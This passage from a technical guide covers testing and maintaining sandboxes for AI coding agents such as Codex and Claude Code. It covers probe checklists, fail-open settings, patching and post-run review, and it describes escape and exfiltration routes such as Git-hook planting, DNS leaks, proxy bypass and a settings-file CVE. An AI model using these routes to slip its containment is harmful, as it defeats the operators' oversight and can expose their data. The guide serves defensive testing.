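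OpenAI's `codex sandbox` command runs any program under the Codex sandbox without involving the model. On macOS it can also log what the sandbox denied. Testing this way is quicker and easier to repeat than testing through the agent, but it skips the path from the model's request to the running command, so at least one test should still cover that path.

The expected result depends on the tier. The checklist below assumes a policy that hides the home folder and allows only listed network destinations.

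| Promise | Harmless test from inside | Expected in a restricted process | Expected in a container or micro-VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code can't read files outside the workspace | Read the marker file in the home folder | Permission error | "No such file" |
| Code can't write outside the workspace | Create `~/sandbox-probe` | Permission error | May succeed, but no such file appears on the host |
| Code can't contact unlisted addresses | Request a page from the team's own unlisted test server | Error from the proxy | Error from the proxy or firewall |
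| Programs can't bypass the proxy | Connect straight to the test server's numeric address | Network error | Network error |
| Data can't leave through DNS | Look up a made-up name in a domain whose name server the team runs | The lookup fails, and no query reaches that server | The same |
| Code can't control the host's Docker service | Start a harmless container on the host, then list containers from inside | Connection error | Connection error, or a list without that container |
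| Code can't read the service's key | Print the variable that normally holds it, using a dummy key | Nothing, or a placeholder | Nothing, or a placeholder |
| Code can't plant a Git hook | Create a harmless file in `.git/hooks` | Permission error | The host's folder stays unchanged if the agent works on a private clone |
| Files can't reach a stranger's account | Upload a marker file to a second test account at an approved service | Error, if the proxy checks accounts | Error, if the proxy checks accounts |
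| Permitted work still succeeds | Edit a workspace file and contact a listed address | Success | Success |

The write test is the easiest to misread. A container or virtual machine has its own home folder, so the command can succeed even when the boundary holds. The tester has to check whether the file appeared on the host.

Anthropic's experience suggests starting tests with the components a team built itself. Testing an upload to a second account would have exposed the gap in Claude Cowork's proxy, which testing only unlisted domains would have missed.

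Some failed attempts leave no log entry on the host. A proxy can record each connection it blocks, but when hostile code looks for a key file that isn't in the guest, the host receives no request to log. The team should note in the checklist where each log entry should appear, and accept that some attempts will be visible only in the guest's own logs, which hostile code may be able to alter.

The checklist covers only the routes the team thought of. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, an open tool from a security consultancy, helps find others. When run inside a sandbox, it reports which files, sockets and other resources it can reach. Its faster mode skips some large folders, so it can miss a socket there. The tool isn't designed for an agent that intercepts and rewrites its output, so anything important in its report needs checking from the host.

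These tests show that the rules are in force, but none of them attacks the kernel or the virtual machine monitor. A team that promises to withstand a kernel flaw therefore has to rely on patching quickly and on specialists who look for such flaws.

### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if, when it can't do its job, the action goes ahead anyway. It fails closed if the action stops.

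Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform isn't supported. This keeps the product usable, and a developer who approves each command may accept it, but it is the wrong choice for an unattended run. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. A team can test this by removing bubblewrap from a spare Linux machine and confirming that the agent won't start.

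Some failures in a product can expose secrets while others keep them safe. If Claude Code's credential proxy can't decrypt traffic, the request goes out with a placeholder instead of the real credential, so the login fails but the credential stays safe. On Linux, Claude Code can also mask a secret within a file by searching for a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unchanged, and commands can read the real secret.

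Codex's optional automatic reviewer fails closed. If it crashes, times out or returns something Codex can't parse, the action doesn't run. Codex's network proxy likewise blocks a connection if it can't look up the destination's address.

When a control fails closed, every fault interrupts work. This may be a few minutes' annoyance on a developer's laptop, but in a service with thousands of users it is an outage, and whoever is on call will be tempted to switch the control off. It is better to decide beforehand who may do that and for how long.

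A bug can also make a control fail open even when its settings look strict. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes such a bug in the runtime that can wrap a whole agent. A policy that listed no allowed domains should have blocked all network access, but the runtime didn't properly enforce it. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists a severity of only 1.8 out of 10, but a team that relied on the runtime to keep code offline could have lost that protection entirely. Testing with a single request to an unlisted server would have revealed the bug.

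### How isolation weakens without notice

The sandbox runtime normally reads its rules from `~/.srt-settings.json`. If that file doesn't exist, the runtime still starts, but it blocks the network and limits writes to a few built-in folders. Anthropic warns against taking a clean start as proof that your settings loaded.

These defaults strictly limit writing and network access, so most forbidden actions in the checklist would still fail, and a tester might miss the problem. Two results would reveal it. Edits to the workspace would fail, because the missing file was supposed to permit them. If the team had added a rule to hide the login keys, that rule would be missing too, so the marker file might be readable.

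The runtime won't start if the settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid, or if a file named with the `--settings` option doesn't exist. Naming the file explicitly is therefore safer, though it doesn't protect against a file that is valid but outdated, which is another reason to test.

On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files only once, at launch, so it can miss files created later. A tester can check for this gap by having the session create a repository in a subfolder and then try to add a hook to it. The write should fail on macOS but may well succeed on Linux. If it succeeds, the team has to record this as an accepted attack or add another control.

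Claude Code's sandbox had a related flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox protected the project's main settings file only if the file existed at startup. If it didn't, hostile code in the sandbox could create the file and include a hook that ran on the host the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. A test on a project that already had the file would not have revealed the flaw, so it makes sense to test protected files both when they exist and when they don't.

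Another risk is that somebody copies Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting from a container to a laptop, where there is no outer boundary. The setting turns on a weaker sandbox meant for use inside an unprivileged container. This sandbox reuses the container's existing `/proc`, which exposes process information that the full sandbox would hide. Anthropic says this considerably weakens security and should be used only if the outer container already provides the isolation.

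For the same situation, OpenAI advises turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container. A malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted repositories.

Ordinary use also loosens a boundary over time. When a user answers a network prompt in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", the host stays allowed in later sessions. After a few months, the working allow-list may be much longer than the one in the threat model. Docker's `sbx policy ls` command lists the network rules in force, and comparing them with the written list takes a few minutes. Tightening a rule may not affect existing sandboxes. For example, if a Docker user changes how new sandboxes mount the shared skills store, existing ones keep their old access until someone recreates them.

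The team should therefore repeat the checklist after every update or settings change, and at the start of any long unattended run. Most of the tests take seconds and are easy to script.

### What the security team can no longer see

Many companies' computers run endpoint detection software, which monitors running programs for signs of an attack. Security teams at these companies, when evaluating the on-device version of Claude Cowork, asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic explained that the isolation that contained Claude also kept the monitoring out. The virtual machine appears to software on the host as a single process whose contents can't be inspected.

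Restricted processes don't have this problem, because they are ordinary processes on the host. Containers on a Linux server are also visible to the host. On a Mac or Windows laptop, though, Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine, so the host's security software can't monitor them either.

Anthropic's remedy for Cowork was to let administrators export event logs, though it concedes this isn't the same as live monitoring. If an agent sends out a customer list at 2 a.m. and an administrator reads the log at 9, the log can help the administrator work out what happened, but only after the list has been sent. Even then, the log may not reveal the leak, because a leak through an approved service looks like any other authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

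Codex can also export events, including the sandbox policy at the start of a session, each approval or refusal, and the results of tool calls. A company can use these events to find sessions that somebody started with the sandbox off. The export is off by default, and Codex sends events in batches. If the command-line version has no network access, the events can't reach the company's collector unless the company adds the collector to the allowed destinations.

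A network proxy outside the guest is a better source of live alerts than monitoring software inside it, which an attacker with root in the guest could disable. Claude Code users can replace the built-in proxy with their own to log traffic, but Claude Code's allow-list then no longer applies to that traffic. The new proxy has to enforce the list itself, and the team should rerun the network tests after the change.

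### Who patches what

Each tier depends on different software, and often on different people to update it.

| Tier | What needs updates | Who usually installs them |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The agent program, the sandbox launcher and the host's operating system | The developer, or the company's device management |
| Container | The host's kernel, the container runtime, and gVisor if used | Whoever runs the host, which may be a cloud provider |
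| Container | Libraries and tools in the image | The team that builds the image |
| Micro-VM | The host's kernel (including KVM), the monitor, the jailer and the processor's firmware | Whoever runs the host, which on a laptop is the developer or the company |
| Micro-VM | The guest's kernel and software | The team that builds the guest's image |
| Any | The agent loop, MCP servers and network proxies | The team that deploys them |

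The division between host and image causes the most confusion, because rebuilding a container image every night does not patch the host's kernel. With a micro-VM, patching the guest's kernel is less urgent than patching the host's.

Installing an update isn't always enough. A kernel update normally takes effect only after a restart, and a running micro-VM keeps using the old monitor until someone replaces it. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, a company can block outdated versions of Claude Code from starting, but the rule doesn't end a session already running. Docker's sandboxes keep their installed packages across restarts, so the packages in a long-lived sandbox can fall months behind.

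Patching too quickly is also risky. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and others within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked. The NSA's outage is the most clearly connected to patching. The director of national intelligence said some systems did "not come back up" after an urgent update for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a language many websites use. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a defect in a network fix.

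In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, says emergency patches fail because companies install them within hours, often without full testing, and because they change "runtimes, kernels and network components". Isolation depends on those same components. If a rushed update breaks a sandbox that fails open, the agent may keep running without it, with no outage to alert anyone.

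Only some flaws need to be dealt with that quickly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. A team can reasonably prioritize flaws that attackers already exploit and that code in the sandbox could reach. Copy Fail met both conditions for ordinary containers. But waiting for proof of exploitation is risky, because Google has reported that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes.

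A workable compromise is to patch one host, rerun the checklist there, and update the others the same day if it passes. Until they are patched, risky jobs can wait or move to a tier the flaw doesn't affect.

### Enforced and recommended boundaries

A company can enforce a boundary, such as an approved container, only if its developers can't switch it off or choose not to use it.

A company can enforce Claude Code's command sandbox through managed settings, which override the developer's own. The three main ones turn the sandbox on, stop Claude Code from starting if the sandbox isn't available, and prevent Claude from rerunning failed commands outside it. With these in place, Claude Code also ignores settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox.

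A company can use managed settings to guarantee that Claude Code's sandbox is on, but developers can still widen it. Managed settings override a developer's choice when the setting is a simple yes or no, whereas Claude Code usually merges lists from different sources. Administrators can lock the lists of network domains and readable folders. Developers can still add to the lists of writable folders and of commands that run outside the sandbox, because administrators can't lock those.

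The policy may also fail to take effect. For example, a security team might put its sandbox rules in a file on every laptop, and another department might later set a default model in Anthropic's online console. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source of settings, here the console, and skips most of the file without a warning. Running `/status` shows which source it used and which it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

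Stronger isolation can also prevent a policy from taking effect. If a company requires Claude Cowork to run entirely in a virtual machine, Claude Code runs inside that machine and can't read the policy stored on the laptop. The virtual machine still limits the session, but rules that exist only in the laptop's policy don't apply.

To find out which controls are enforced, a tester should log in as an ordinary developer and try to turn off the sandbox, add a command to the excluded list, and start the agent outside the approved container. If an attempt succeeds, the control it bypassed is only a recommendation, and the threat model shouldn't rely on it unless somebody regularly checks that developers follow it.

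### After an unattended run

Inspection is easier if the project was clean beforehand. OpenAI recommends committing or setting aside unfinished work before handing a task to Codex, so that any uncommitted change afterward comes from the agent. For folders outside version control, changes can be identified using a list of files and their checksums, made beforehand and kept where the agent can't write.

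The reviewer should work from the host and look at files as plain text before opening the project in an editor or running a build:

- Changed and new files in the project, including those that Git ignores. Build files and automated jobs deserve the most attention.
- Git hooks and settings, including, on Linux, those of any repository that the session created.
- Every other location the agent could write to, such as temporary folders, the agent's own configuration and memory files, and stores shared with other sandboxes.
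- The permission rules and allowed hosts, in case the session added any.
- The logs, for refused connections, unexpected tool calls and commands that ran outside the sandbox. A burst of refusals may be only a badly configured package manager, but the reviewer should find out.
- The records of outside services the agent could use. A pushed branch or a deleted database entry leaves no trace in the workspace.

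If anything looks wrong, the team should revoke the session's credentials before investigating. It should also copy the logs and any suspicious files to another machine before deleting the container or virtual machine, because deleting it destroys much of the evidence.
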